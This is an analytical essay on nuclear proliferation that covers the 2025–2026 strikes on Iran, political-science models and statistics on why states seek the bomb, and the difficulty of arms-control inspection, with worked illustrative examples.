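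Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a 12-day campaign that destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it the day the bombing began. They have not seen it since, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is, whether it still works or whether it holds any nuclear material.

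Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Global Times' *US, Iran electronically sign memorandum of understanding to end war* (2026), and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired on targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Years before the strikes, Fuhrmann wrote that the prospect of Iran closing the strait might deter an attack. He also warned that an attack was less likely to succeed in Iran, which had many nuclear sites, than in Iraq or Syria, where Israel had only one plant to destroy.

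Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April and then a memorandum of understanding, which Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) gives the memorandum's nuclear terms. Iran repeated its promise never to obtain nuclear weapons and agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all sanctions. The two sides had 60 days, which could be extended, to negotiate everything else, including whether Iran could keep enriching uranium. Within about two weeks the United States was bombing Iran again, after blaming it for drone attacks on two ships.

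The talks never recovered, although in September Iran offered to reopen the strait and start nuclear negotiations on seven conditions. The United States accepted some of the conditions, but Mohsen Rezaei, the supreme leader's representative on the national security council, called this inadequate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026) reports that both sides spent October threatening to escalate while saying they still wanted an agreement. Vice President Vance then wrote to Rezaei to propose direct talks. Iran's foreign minister welcomed the letter but saw no need to meet yet.

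On 12 November, after his party had lost ground in the midterm elections, Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vance to domestic work. He had already told reporters that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) calls a new American offensive unlikely for now because he would face opposition in both parties. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the supreme leader had not authorized talks and that Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged plants, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

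### What is known about Iran's intentions

Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. In June 2026 the IAEA told its members that it had no information on the enriched uranium (Ynetnews, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). Its only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged power station at Bushehr (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). Eslami now says the agency has no inspectors in Iran. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

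The IAEA believes that Iran keeps much of the uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, and in November it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. The Arms Control Association presumes that the agency is worried about Iran moving material towards the enrichment plant, whose location Iran has not declared. Nobody has published evidence that this is happening, and the vehicles could just as well be there to clear rubble or strengthen the entrance.

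Iran may be refusing to admit inspectors because it is hiding work on a bomb, or because it fears that whatever they record will help the next bombing raid. The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the country was under threat of attack, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed. Iran might say this in either case. But the fear of helping an attacker is reasonable, and Moscow had the same reason to refuse the survey in the American plan of 1946.

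Iranian politicians disagree publicly about nuclear policy. Pezeshkian said in October that Iran was not seeking nuclear weapons. In September a member of parliament proposed leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that after two attacks membership brought Iran only harm. Veto (2026), an Egyptian newspaper, quoted another member as saying that senior officials had ruled out leaving. That member thought Iran should leave only once it had a bomb, because announcing its departure earlier would be damaging. By mid-November parliament was also debating a change of nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

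None of this shows that Iran's new supreme leader has decided to build a bomb. The attacks have given him a stronger motive than his father had, because Iran stayed short of a weapon and was still bombed in two campaigns. The United States considered attacking North Korea in 1994 but has never done so. The attacks have also left him with fewer nuclear facilities, and his enemies watch the rest closely. He could reasonably conclude both that he needs a bomb and that trying to build one would bring a third attack before he finished.

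### Threat as a cause

The order of events is a useful check on the idea that a rival's bomb causes a state to build one.

| State | Main nuclear adversary and when it got the bomb | When the state's leaders sought one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Soviet Union, 1949 | January 1947 | Test in 1952 |
| China | United States, 1945 | January 1955 | Test in 1964 |
| Pakistan | India, first device in 1974 | January 1972 | Able to build weapons by the mid-to-late 1980s |
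| India | China, 1964 | No single decision | Device in 1974, usable weapons in the late 1980s |
| Iraq | Israel, about 1967 | Interest in the 1970s, secret programme from 1981 | No bomb, programme dismantled after 1991 |
| Egypt | Israel, about 1967 | Limited interest in the 1960s | No bomb |
| Iran | United States, 1945, and Israel, about 1967 | Weapons project until 2003 | No known bomb |

Britain and Pakistan decided to build the bomb before their main adversaries had one. Both expected their adversaries to get it, but they also had other motives. Pakistan had just lost a conventional war, and Britain was worried about its standing with an ally. China comes closest to the Soviet case. Its leader faced threats from a country that had the bomb when China did not, feared coercion more than destruction, and spent heavily to end the monopoly even though China was poor. The nuclear threat explains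 both China's decision and its haste. It also explains why India's interest rose after 1964, but not India's long delay.

Egypt fits the pattern worst. Israel had a nuclear monopoly over Egypt and Iraq at the same time. Egypt was closer to Israel and had lost more to it, yet only Iraq persisted with its programme, so the size of the threat cannot account for the difference. Saddam Hussein had oil money and wanted to fight Israel again, while Egypt's leaders were short of money and, after 1973, found they could recover the Sinai by negotiating. Egypt had let its programme lapse about ten years before the peace treaty, so peace cannot be the whole explanation.

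These seven states were also hand-picked, and all of them at least considered building a bomb. A fair test of whether threat drives states to seek one would include the many countries that faced a nuclear power and never started a programme. It would also include South Korea and Taiwan, which had nuclear-armed adversaries and began weapons work but gave it up under pressure from the United States, their protector.

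Nuclear-armed states' attempts to stop their rivals from building the bomb had mixed results. Denying help slowed Britain, China and Pakistan without stopping them, and the raid on Osirak led Iraq to continue its programme in secret. While it lasted, the 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country's programme more than the 2025 bombing is known to have done, because inspectors could measure what Iran had. It lasted only until a new American president withdrew from it. Any new agreement would face Fearon's commitment problem, since Iran would have to give up its uranium in return for promises that a later president could break.

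## What models and statistics say about who builds

Political scientists have looked for a pattern that would cover countries as different as Iraq, Egypt and India. They have used formal models to work out what each side would do if it expected the other to act in its own interest, and they have run statistics on every country with usable data. Earlier theorists relied mostly on the threats states faced, and expected far more states to build bombs than have. Only ten states have made nuclear weapons, while more than a dozen others ran programmes with a military purpose and then stopped.

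### Willingness and opportunity

In *Nuclear Politics* (2016), Debs and Monteiro argue that a state builds the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the bomb would improve its security by more than the programme costs, which requires a grave threat and no ally it can trust to meet that threat. It has the opportunity if its adversary would lose more by attacking the programme than by living with the bomb. Otherwise the threat of preventive war is credible even if unspoken, and a state that sees this will often give up. In their view, this is why so many states start programmes and abandon them.

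Conventional strength has opposite effects on the two conditions. A strong army makes a bomb less useful, but it also means that an attacker would suffer heavier losses. A weak state would gain most from a bomb but has the least chance of finishing one. A protective ally likewise reduces the need for a bomb but shields the programme from attack. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) therefore expect only two kinds of state to decide that they must have the bomb: very powerful ones, and weak ones whose allies have not given them firm guarantees.

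| A state under grave threat | Willing? | Has the opportunity? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, no protector | Yes, if the threat is bad enough | Yes | Soviet Union, built |
| Weak, no protector | Yes | No | Iraq, stopped |
| Weak, with a protector it cannot fully rely on | Yes | Yes | Pakistan, built |
| Any, with a protector it can rely on | No | Usually | South Korea, has not built |

The theory explains Stalin's opportunity to build the bomb well, because fighting the Red Army to stop his programme would have done the United States far more harm than most American officials thought the monopoly was worth. His willingness is harder to explain. The theory implies that a state with the largest army in Europe would want a bomb only under a grave threat, yet Stalin was sending soldiers home, which suggests he did not see one. The theory fits if "grave threat" includes American pressure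 over the postwar settlement and the world war that Stalin expected to come eventually, but almost any great power has worries of that kind.

Iraq had no protector willing to fight for it and was too weak to deter either the Israeli raid of 1981 or the Gulf War. The raid took away one route to a bomb without making Saddam Hussein want one any less, so it is useful to consider a state's desire for a bomb separately from its opportunity to build one.

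Debs and Monteiro say that no weak state has ever succeeded in building the bomb without a nuclear ally committed to retaliating if it was attacked. This claim depends on judgements about who was weak and who had protection. They list North Korea among states with "loose" allies, although its artillery, which can reach Seoul, may have done as much as China to discourage an American attack. They also judge threat by how leaders perceived it, so the hindsight that Sagan complained about could affect their judgements.

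The theory also implies that a protector's threat to abandon an ally can stop it from building the bomb only if the ally is weak, because a strong ally could finish the bomb alone. The protector has to win over a strong ally with firmer guarantees, troops or conventional arms. Bhutto suggested this trade in 1974, in a remark quoted at the front of Debs and Monteiro's book, when he said that Pakistan would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if its conventional arms were sufficient. He had asked his scientists for a bomb two years earlier, so he may just have been bargaining for conventional arms.

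### When is a preventive war worth fighting?

The numbers in this example are invented. A holder and a rival are competing over something worth 1 a year, such as influence in a region. Both value next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, those of the year after at 0.81, and so on. If the rival gets a bomb, 0.2 of each year's stakes will shift from the holder to the rival, starting next year.

In today's terms, the holder would lose 0.18 next year, 0.162 the year after, and a little less each year after that. The total is:

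0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.8

Everything in dispute, added up in the same way, is worth 10, so the holder would lose 1.8, or 18 per cent of the total, if the rival got the bomb. The holder attacks if it would lose less than that in a war that was sure to stop the programme, and tolerates the bomb if it would lose more.

A strong rival army raises the holder's cost of war. If that cost is 1, the holder's threat is credible, and a rival that expects to be caught will not start building. If it is 3, the rival can build openly. The rival gains the 1.8 that the holder loses, so it is willing to build if the programme costs less than that. If an ally's partial protection meant that a bomb would win the rival only 0.1 of the stakes, the bomb would be worth 0.9, and the rival would no longer be willing to build at a programme cost of 1.

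The two sides may also be able to make a deal. If war would cost the holder 3 and the programme would cost the rival 0.5, the rival builds and gains a net 1.3. The holder could instead concede 0.15 a year, starting now. It would give up 1.5 in all, which is less than the 1.8 it would lose if the rival built, and the rival would get 1.5 instead of 1.3. Taking this year's concession and building anyway would bring the rival only 0.15 − 0.5 + 1.8 = 1.45.

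Spaniel (2019) found the same three outcomes in a general model. A credible threat of war deters the rival from building, a high enough cost of building deters it without any threat, and between these extremes the holder buys the rival off at once. In Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, Spaniel concludes that explaining why a state built a bomb requires explaining why bargaining failed. In the Soviet case, he attributes the failure to American war-weariness, which Stalin could expect to pass.

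### What secrecy changes

In the example so far, the holder can see the programme. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) showed that the risk of war depends on this. They pointed out that most of the large, rapid power shifts that can cause preventive wars come from a decision to arm. If the other side can see that decision perfectly, the threat of war is enough to deter it. If a state can hide its programme, it may try to present its adversary with a finished bomb. The adversary knows this and may attack without firm evidence.

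If the rival can keep its programme secret, the holder has to choose between attacking and waiting without knowing whether a programme exists. As before, war lowers the holder's payoff by 1 and the programme lowers the rival's by 0.5. A rival that was sure the holder would attack would not start a programme, and the holder would then have no reason to attack. But if the rival was sure the holder would wait, it would build, and the holder would then do better to attack. The only stable outcome is therefore for both sides to act unpredictably.

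The rival builds just often enough that the holder loses the same on average whether it attacks or waits. The holder loses 1.8 if it waits when there is a programme, so the rival builds with a probability of 1 / 1.8, or 56 per cent. The holder waits just often enough that the rival's expected gain equals the cost of building, so it waits with a probability of 0.5 / 1.8, or 28 per cent. The second column below gives the same calculation for a holder that loses less by fighting.

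| Outcome | War costs the holder 1 | War costs the holder 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival builds and the holder waits: a surprise bomb | 15% | 8% |
| The rival builds and the holder attacks | 40% | 20% |
| The rival does not build and the holder attacks: a mistaken war | 32% | 52% |
| The rival does not build and the holder waits | 12% | 20% |

These percentages are far too high for the real world, where governments have some intelligence about their rivals and can negotiate. But they show that a surprise bomb or a mistaken war can occur even when both sides are rational. They also show an odd effect of military superiority. When the holder would lose little in a war, the rival builds less often, so more of the holder's attacks hit a country with no programme.

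Debs and Monteiro see the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a war of this kind. The United States was so much stronger that it expected to lose little by fighting, so it was willing to go to war on doubtful evidence. Iraq had no nuclear programme. Debs and Monteiro also judge that no state has ever secretly finished a bomb while facing a credible threat of attack. Only the date of the Soviet test in 1949 surprised Washington, so more openness would probably have changed American forecasts but not the outcome.

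### Watching and waiting

A real programme takes years, so the monopoly holder can delay deciding whether to attack. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a holder that watches the programme and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. Waiting may avoid an unnecessary war, since the programme could stall, but the holder may wait too long.

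In the Bas and Coe model, the rival's programme has an early stage and a final stage, and the rival keeps investing in it unless the two sides make a deal. Each period, the rival has some chance of completing the current stage, and the holder has some chance of learning which stage the programme has reached. The holder attacks if it learns that the final stage has begun. If it learns nothing, it grows more suspicious, because the rival has had more time to reach the final stage unseen.

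Suppose that a year's work has a 20 per cent chance of completing the early stage and a 10 per cent chance of completing the final one, and that everyone would know at once if the rival had a bomb. Under their formula for this suspicion, the holder should put the chance that the rival has reached the final stage at 18 per cent after one year without news, 32 per cent after two, 43 per cent after three and 52 per cent after four. A holder that attacks once the final stage is more likely than not would therefore attack after the fourth year. A reliable report that the programme was still in its early stage would reset the chance to zero and restart the count.

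If the early stage is slower than the final one, the holder may never attack. For example, if the early stage has a 10 per cent chance of completion each year and the final stage 30 per cent, the holder never puts the chance that its rival has reached the final stage above 26 per cent, however long it goes without seeing a bomb. A rival that had reached the final stage would probably have finished the bomb by then.

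The CIA's forecasts did not follow this logic. Years with little news from inside the Soviet programme should have made the agency expect a bomb sooner, not later. Bas and Coe's model would not have predicted an attack in any case, because in it the state with the monopoly attacks only if a rival's bomb would harm it more than a war would.

Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain the outcomes of most confrontations between a state building a bomb and a potential attacker. Debs and Monteiro's theory better predicts which states are at risk of attack, while Bas and Coe's is more informative about when that risk is highest. Bas and Coe also warn that slowing a programme or monitoring it better may encourage a state to build. One possible reason is that a monopoly holder confident of spotting the last step towards a bomb has less reason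 to attack early, so the rival is safer in the meantime.

### Early deals and late deals

Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, extended this approach to agreements. They found that two states can make a deal to stop a programme only if they would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. A deal is most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, and is unlikely in between.

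If the rival breaks an early deal, the holder can credibly threaten only sanctions, because the bomb is still far off, but if the rival breaks a late deal, the holder can credibly threaten to attack at once. Bas and Coe show that the late deal must still offer the rival more, because the rival is giving up a bomb it has nearly finished. A rival that expects such an offer will refuse an early deal and keep working on the bomb until the better offer comes. Bas and Coe found support for these predictions in the record of past deals. The 2015 agreement with Iran looks like a late deal, since Iran had thousands of centrifuges running and Israel and the United States had both spoken openly of attack.

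The Baruch Plan came early in the Soviet programme, before Kurchatov had started a reactor. By Bas and Coe's reasoning, it was still unlikely to succeed because the United States was not going to attack or impose serious sanctions if Stalin refused. In Spaniel's model, by contrast, the holder of a nuclear monopoly has the most reason to buy off its rival when it cannot threaten war, so he needs the shift in American willingness to fight to explain why no deal followed. Both accounts fit the failure in 1946, so the Soviet case doesn't show which is right. It counts against the idea that goodwill alone would have been enough, because in both models Stalin would also have needed a material reason to stop.

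### What the statistics show

Models show what follows from their assumptions. To find out which conditions are associated with building a bomb in practice, researchers compare states that sought one with states that did not, usually with one observation per country per year.

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004), covers 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and distinguishes between exploring the option of a bomb, pursuing one and acquiring one. States with long-running rivalries and frequent military disputes were more likely to move towards the bomb, and states with a guarantee from a great power were less likely to. Greater industrial capacity made a bomb more likely. Rising income did too in poor countries, but in rich countries the relationship weakened or reversed. Countries that traded more internationally were less likely to seek a bomb.

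*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007), covers 1939 to 1992 and separates running a weapons programme from having a weapon. Security concerns helped predict both. Technical capacity also helped predict which states had programmes, while economic capacity and domestic politics helped predict which had weapons. States that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, but this must be partly because governments with no interest in a bomb found it easy to sign.

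These results broadly support Debs and Monteiro's emphasis on threats and allies, but the influence of allies is hard to determine. Debs and Monteiro cite a study in which Dan Reiter found no effect from stationing American troops in an allied country. In South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, however, fear that American troops would leave was a major reason for starting weapons work. These could both be true if the United States sends troops mainly to the countries in greatest danger, which are also the most tempted to build.

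Foreign technical help raises the same difficulty. Matthew Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that states receiving sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire weapons. Debs and Monteiro reply that the states that most want a bomb also look hardest for help, and that several states built bombs despite determined efforts to cut off their supplies.

Mark Bell tested the whole body of work in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016). He checked whether each factor still mattered when combined with many different sets of other factors. He also fitted models to part of the data and used them to predict the rest, which shows whether a model has found a general pattern or only fits the cases it was built on. Few of the factors held up well, and the standard explanations did little to improve the predictions. Security may still matter a great deal, since researchers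 often measure it crudely, for example by counting disputes, but these models are a poor basis for forecasting which country will build next.

### What a nuclear-armed rival adds

The statistics are weakest on how much a rival's bomb raises a state's chances of building its own, which is the question that matters most for a monopoly. Singh and Way's main measures of threat do not separate nuclear rivals from conventional ones. A conventional rivalry can also lead both sides to want bombs, as it did with India and Pakistan, so one side getting the bomb first may do little to make the other more likely to build.

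Studies of whether one state's bomb leads its neighbours to build have reached different conclusions. Philipp Bleek's *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation?: Why Nuclear Dominoes Rarely Fall* (2010) argues that it rarely does. Nicholas Miller's *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014) argues that states have reacted to a rival's nuclear progress more often than scholars think, but that many did not finish a bomb because the United States, fearing a chain reaction, worked hard to stop them. If Miller is right, counting only the states that built a bomb understates how strongly a nuclear-armed rival motivates a state to seek one. A rival's bomb is also rarely enough by itself, because outside pressure can overcome that motive.

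Only ten states have built nuclear bombs, so any estimate is fragile. China, France, India and North Korea clearly had a nuclear-armed main adversary when they decided to build them. The United States, Britain, Israel and Pakistan did not. The Soviet Union belongs in the first group if its decision dates from August 1945 and in the second if it dates from 1942. South Africa belongs in the first group only if the Soviet Union counts as its main adversary.

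To illustrate how much these two cases matter, suppose a dataset has 1,000 yearly observations of countries with a nuclear-armed rival and 5,000 of countries without one, and that ten countries in it built bombs.

| Where the Soviet Union and South Africa are placed | Builders with a nuclear-armed rival | Builders without one | How many times likelier a state is to build with such a rival | 95% range |
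|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear-armed rival | 4 | 6 | 3.3 | 0.7 to 14 |
| Nuclear-armed rival | 6 | 4 | 7.5 | 1.8 to 36 |

The data in the first row are consistent with a nuclear-armed rival making no difference. From the second row, a researcher would report a large and statistically significant effect. The whole difference comes from two debatable choices about history. The true uncertainty is even greater, because the ten decisions were not independent and the two groups of countries differ in many other ways.

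Researchers can get more cases by counting every state that started a programme, but then they have to decide what counts as a start. It could be a physicist's early research, a secret committee or a half-built reactor. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that datasets give different dates for the same programmes. The estimates are therefore consistent with a strong effect but do not prove one. The best evidence that a monopoly can push a rival to build still comes from individual decisions, above all Stalin's in 1945 and Mao's in 1955.

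### Prestige and domestic politics

Scholars who stress prestige or domestic politics have good reason not to accept the security theorists' reading of the evidence, because leaders have to interpret a threat before they can respond to it. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that some leaders see their nation as opposed to an enemy and at least its equal. Such leaders feel both fear and pride, and are drawn to what he calls "the terrible beauty of a homemade mushroom cloud". Another leader in the same position might see no need for a bomb.

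Debs and Monteiro grant that a leader's psychology may affect how threatening the world looks, but they expect the actual strength of adversaries and allies to explain more. This does not fully answer Hymans, because if personality helps determine perceived threat, and perceived threat is a condition for building the bomb, then personality is part of Debs and Monteiro's own theory.

Singh and Way's result on trade fits Solingen's argument that governments seeking foreign investment avoid the bomb, though it may partly reflect conflict, since countries with dangerous neighbours often trade less. Debs and Monteiro also object to the exceptions she allows. She expects that even an outward-looking government may seek a bomb if an inward-looking neighbour is doing so, yet South Korea did not build one when North Korea did. Her theory also does not explain why some inward-looking regimes, such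 as China and Pakistan, succeeded in building a bomb when Egypt and Libya did not.

Norms against the bomb can explain little about the early decisions, since six of the ten states that have built bombs had them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Prestige may explain more, but no standard dataset measures it well. Figures for income, trade or disputes do not capture a government's desire for status, so a statistical model's estimate of the effect of security may include some of the effect of status.

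Hymans also argues, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), that programmes since 1970 have taken so long because badly run states mismanage their scientists, an explanation that doesn't depend on motive. Debs and Monteiro accept that poor management causes delay, which they add gives a state's enemies more time to attack, and Iraq fits both accounts.

The disagreement is much more about willingness than opportunity. If Radchenko is right that Stalin mainly wanted status, no American assurance about security would have satisfied him. The United States would still have had to choose between tolerating the Soviet programme and fighting the Red Army to stop it.

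## Arms control after the monopoly ended, and why it is rare

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly but did not settle the dispute over inspection. The two superpowers helped found an international atomic agency only eight years after the test, and did not sign a treaty restricting their own bomb programmes until fourteen years after it.

### What the superpowers agreed to

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to which the nuclear powers would give fissile material for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It promotes atomic power and inspects plants to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their plants, their bombs and the right to make more. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have taken over the dangerous plants. Under the IAEA, countries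 own the plants and the agency inspects them, an arrangement the American consultants had thought hopeless.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground and build as many bombs as they liked. Unlike the 1946 American plan, the treaty needed no inspectors, because other countries can detect the banned tests from a distance, as Fermi and Rabi had pointed out in 1949. Underground tests are harder to identify, since a small one can look like an earthquake. Moscow accepted a few inspections in principle, but Washington wanted more, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

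Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise not to pass bombs to others and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promise never to acquire bombs and accept IAEA inspection. The American and Soviet plans of 1946 would both have ended with no country owning a bomb, but the 1968 treaty let the superpowers keep theirs.

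The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first limits on missiles in May 1972. One agreement restricted defences against missiles, and another froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side used its own satellites to check on the other. Neither had to open its territory, as Baruch had proposed, or destroy its bombs, as Gromyko had proposed.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

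In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse arms control because inspectors would also learn military secrets, such as where the bases are and how weak the army is. For an agreement to work, inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not enough to help an attacker. Many scholars explain the rarity of arms control by the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in.

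In each period of their model, state A offers state B a share of whatever the two are disputing, and B decides whether to admit A's inspectors and whether to arm. A can also start a conflict, which might be a war, an air strike or an arms race.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | What it costs B to try to arm for one period |
| λ | The chance that the attempt succeeds in that period |
| τ | The chance that A detects the attempt in that period, which is higher if B admits inspectors |
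| δ | How much each side values the next period compared with this one |
| Wn | What B can expect from a conflict once it has armed |
| Wo | What A can expect from a conflict with an unarmed B that has admitted inspectors |
| V | What B can expect if there is no deal |
| S | What a deal saves the two sides together |

B will keep a deal only if cheating does not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(Wn − V) − k

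The right side is B's expected gain from cheating for one period. The left side is what B risks losing, weighted by the chance that the cheating comes to light. If A's satellites and spies make τ high enough, the two can do without inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman call the result a closed deal. Otherwise they need an open deal, with inspectors, and then A must also prefer the deal to attacking a state whose secrets it has seen:

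1 + δWo − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Wo rises as inspection becomes more thorough, so this condition sets a ceiling on τ, while the first condition sets a floor. When A's own intelligence is not good enough for a closed deal, a deal is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stakes are worth 1 a year, or 10 in all when δ is 0.9. A year's attempt costs B 0.1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and an armed B could expect 6 from a conflict. If B kept trying until it succeeded, it would spend 0.526 on average, which a deal would save, and could expect 2.32 after that spending. Cheating for a year is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 2.32) − 0.1, or 0.23. But cheating also puts the deal's savings at risk, with an expected loss of 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.526, where τ is A's chance each year of catching B. This loss reaches 0.23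 when τ is 0.43, so A needs at least a 43 per cent chance each year of catching B to deter it from cheating.

With the same numbers, A will keep the deal only if Wo is no more than about 7.4. Suppose A could expect 6 from a conflict with a closed B. If inspections good enough to reach 43 per cent raised this to 7, a deal would be possible. If they raised it to 8, A would gain more by using what the inspectors had learned than by keeping its promise, so B would not let them in.

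Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This revises Debs and Monteiro's account, in which secrecy about arming is enough to cause a war. For Coe and Vaynman, secrecy persists because the inspecting state cannot commit itself not to exploit what it sees, which is another case of Fearon's commitment problem.

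The model leaves out a leader's dislike of foreign officials having authority on his territory. A 1963 American government paper, which Coe and Vaynman cite, listed this as the second Soviet objection to inspection, after the fear of revealing targets.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until shortly before the American invasion of 2003. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the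 obstruction as proof that Saddam was hiding weapons. He did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so any deal would have required thorough inspection for as long as he ruled.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Civil factories could switch to making bombers, and conscripts could quickly fill out an army, so limits on either force would have required inspectors. Inspection can threaten a state's alliances as well as its defences. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors would find its stocks of war material "dwindled to a dangerously low level", while British ministers worried mainly that France would learn that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

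As early as 1951, a CIA estimate concluded that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less able to conceal things but would also expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with inspectors on site. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections either. SALT I succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count launchers from space. Satellites could not count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites, but they also note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 it had caught up in missiles, so comparing the two negotiations cannot separate the effect of satellites from the effect of the Soviet buildup.

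The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is better evidence for the theory. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that Soviet inspectors could demand the same in the United States. The final treaty gave American inspectors access to only one Soviet missile factory, where they used an X-ray scanner at the gate to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s without opening the canisters.

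Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much inspections could hurt them. In 1986 the head of the General Staff warned the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him because they had decided that secrecy mostly protected the generals from embarrassment. This makes the theory harder to test, because a few years earlier Soviet leaders had thought much the same secrets too dangerous to reveal.

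Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure indicates how important the cases are, but it does not measure how much of the spending better inspection methods could have prevented.

### Technologies with civil and military uses

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have since studied which technologies make inspection most difficult. They rate each technology on how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civil ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to see more. If the technology is everywhere, they learn more than they need to. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies, which fall into four groups:

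| Military and civil uses | How widely used | Examples | Prospects for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | In a few roles | Long-range ballistic missiles | Best |
| Easy to tell apart | Almost everywhere | Warships, aircraft | Fair, with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | In a few roles | Nuclear technology | Fair, with intrusive inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Almost everywhere | Drones, cyber weapons, weapons against satellites | Very poor |

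The American consultants of 1946 recognized that civil and military atomic plants look alike, and concluded that inspection could not work. But Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments can tolerate intrusive inspection of nuclear plants because there are few of them and inspecting them reveals little about the rest of the country. This helps explain why so many countries have accepted IAEA inspectors, but it cannot explain why talks failed in 1946 and succeeded in 1968, since their theory classifies nuclear technology the same way in both years.

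### The model applied to 1946

Coe and Vaynman's model can be applied to the talks of 1946, though they do not discuss them. Even the minimum inspection needed for a deal was extensive. A first bomb changes the balance of power far more than a 101st, so a ban on bombs requires closer monitoring than a cap on their number, and the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union to help with that monitoring.

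The Soviet Union could accept very little inspection. The uranium survey in the American plan would have revealed far more than a visit to a few plants, and might have shown American bombers where to strike when the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with. Washington could not convincingly promise not to use the information. On this reading, no level of inspection would have satisfied both governments while the monopoly lasted.

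Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. The Atomic Development Authority was meant to be international, but Stalin had little reason to trust a body created by the American majority in the United Nations to keep Soviet secrets.

There are two reasons not to rely on this explanation alone. First, the American arsenal was still tiny and the Red Army could retaliate against Western Europe, so the survey might have been less dangerous than Moscow feared. Second, Stalin seems to have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. In the model, B will give up arming for a large enough reward, but nobody knows whether any reward would have been large enough for Stalin.

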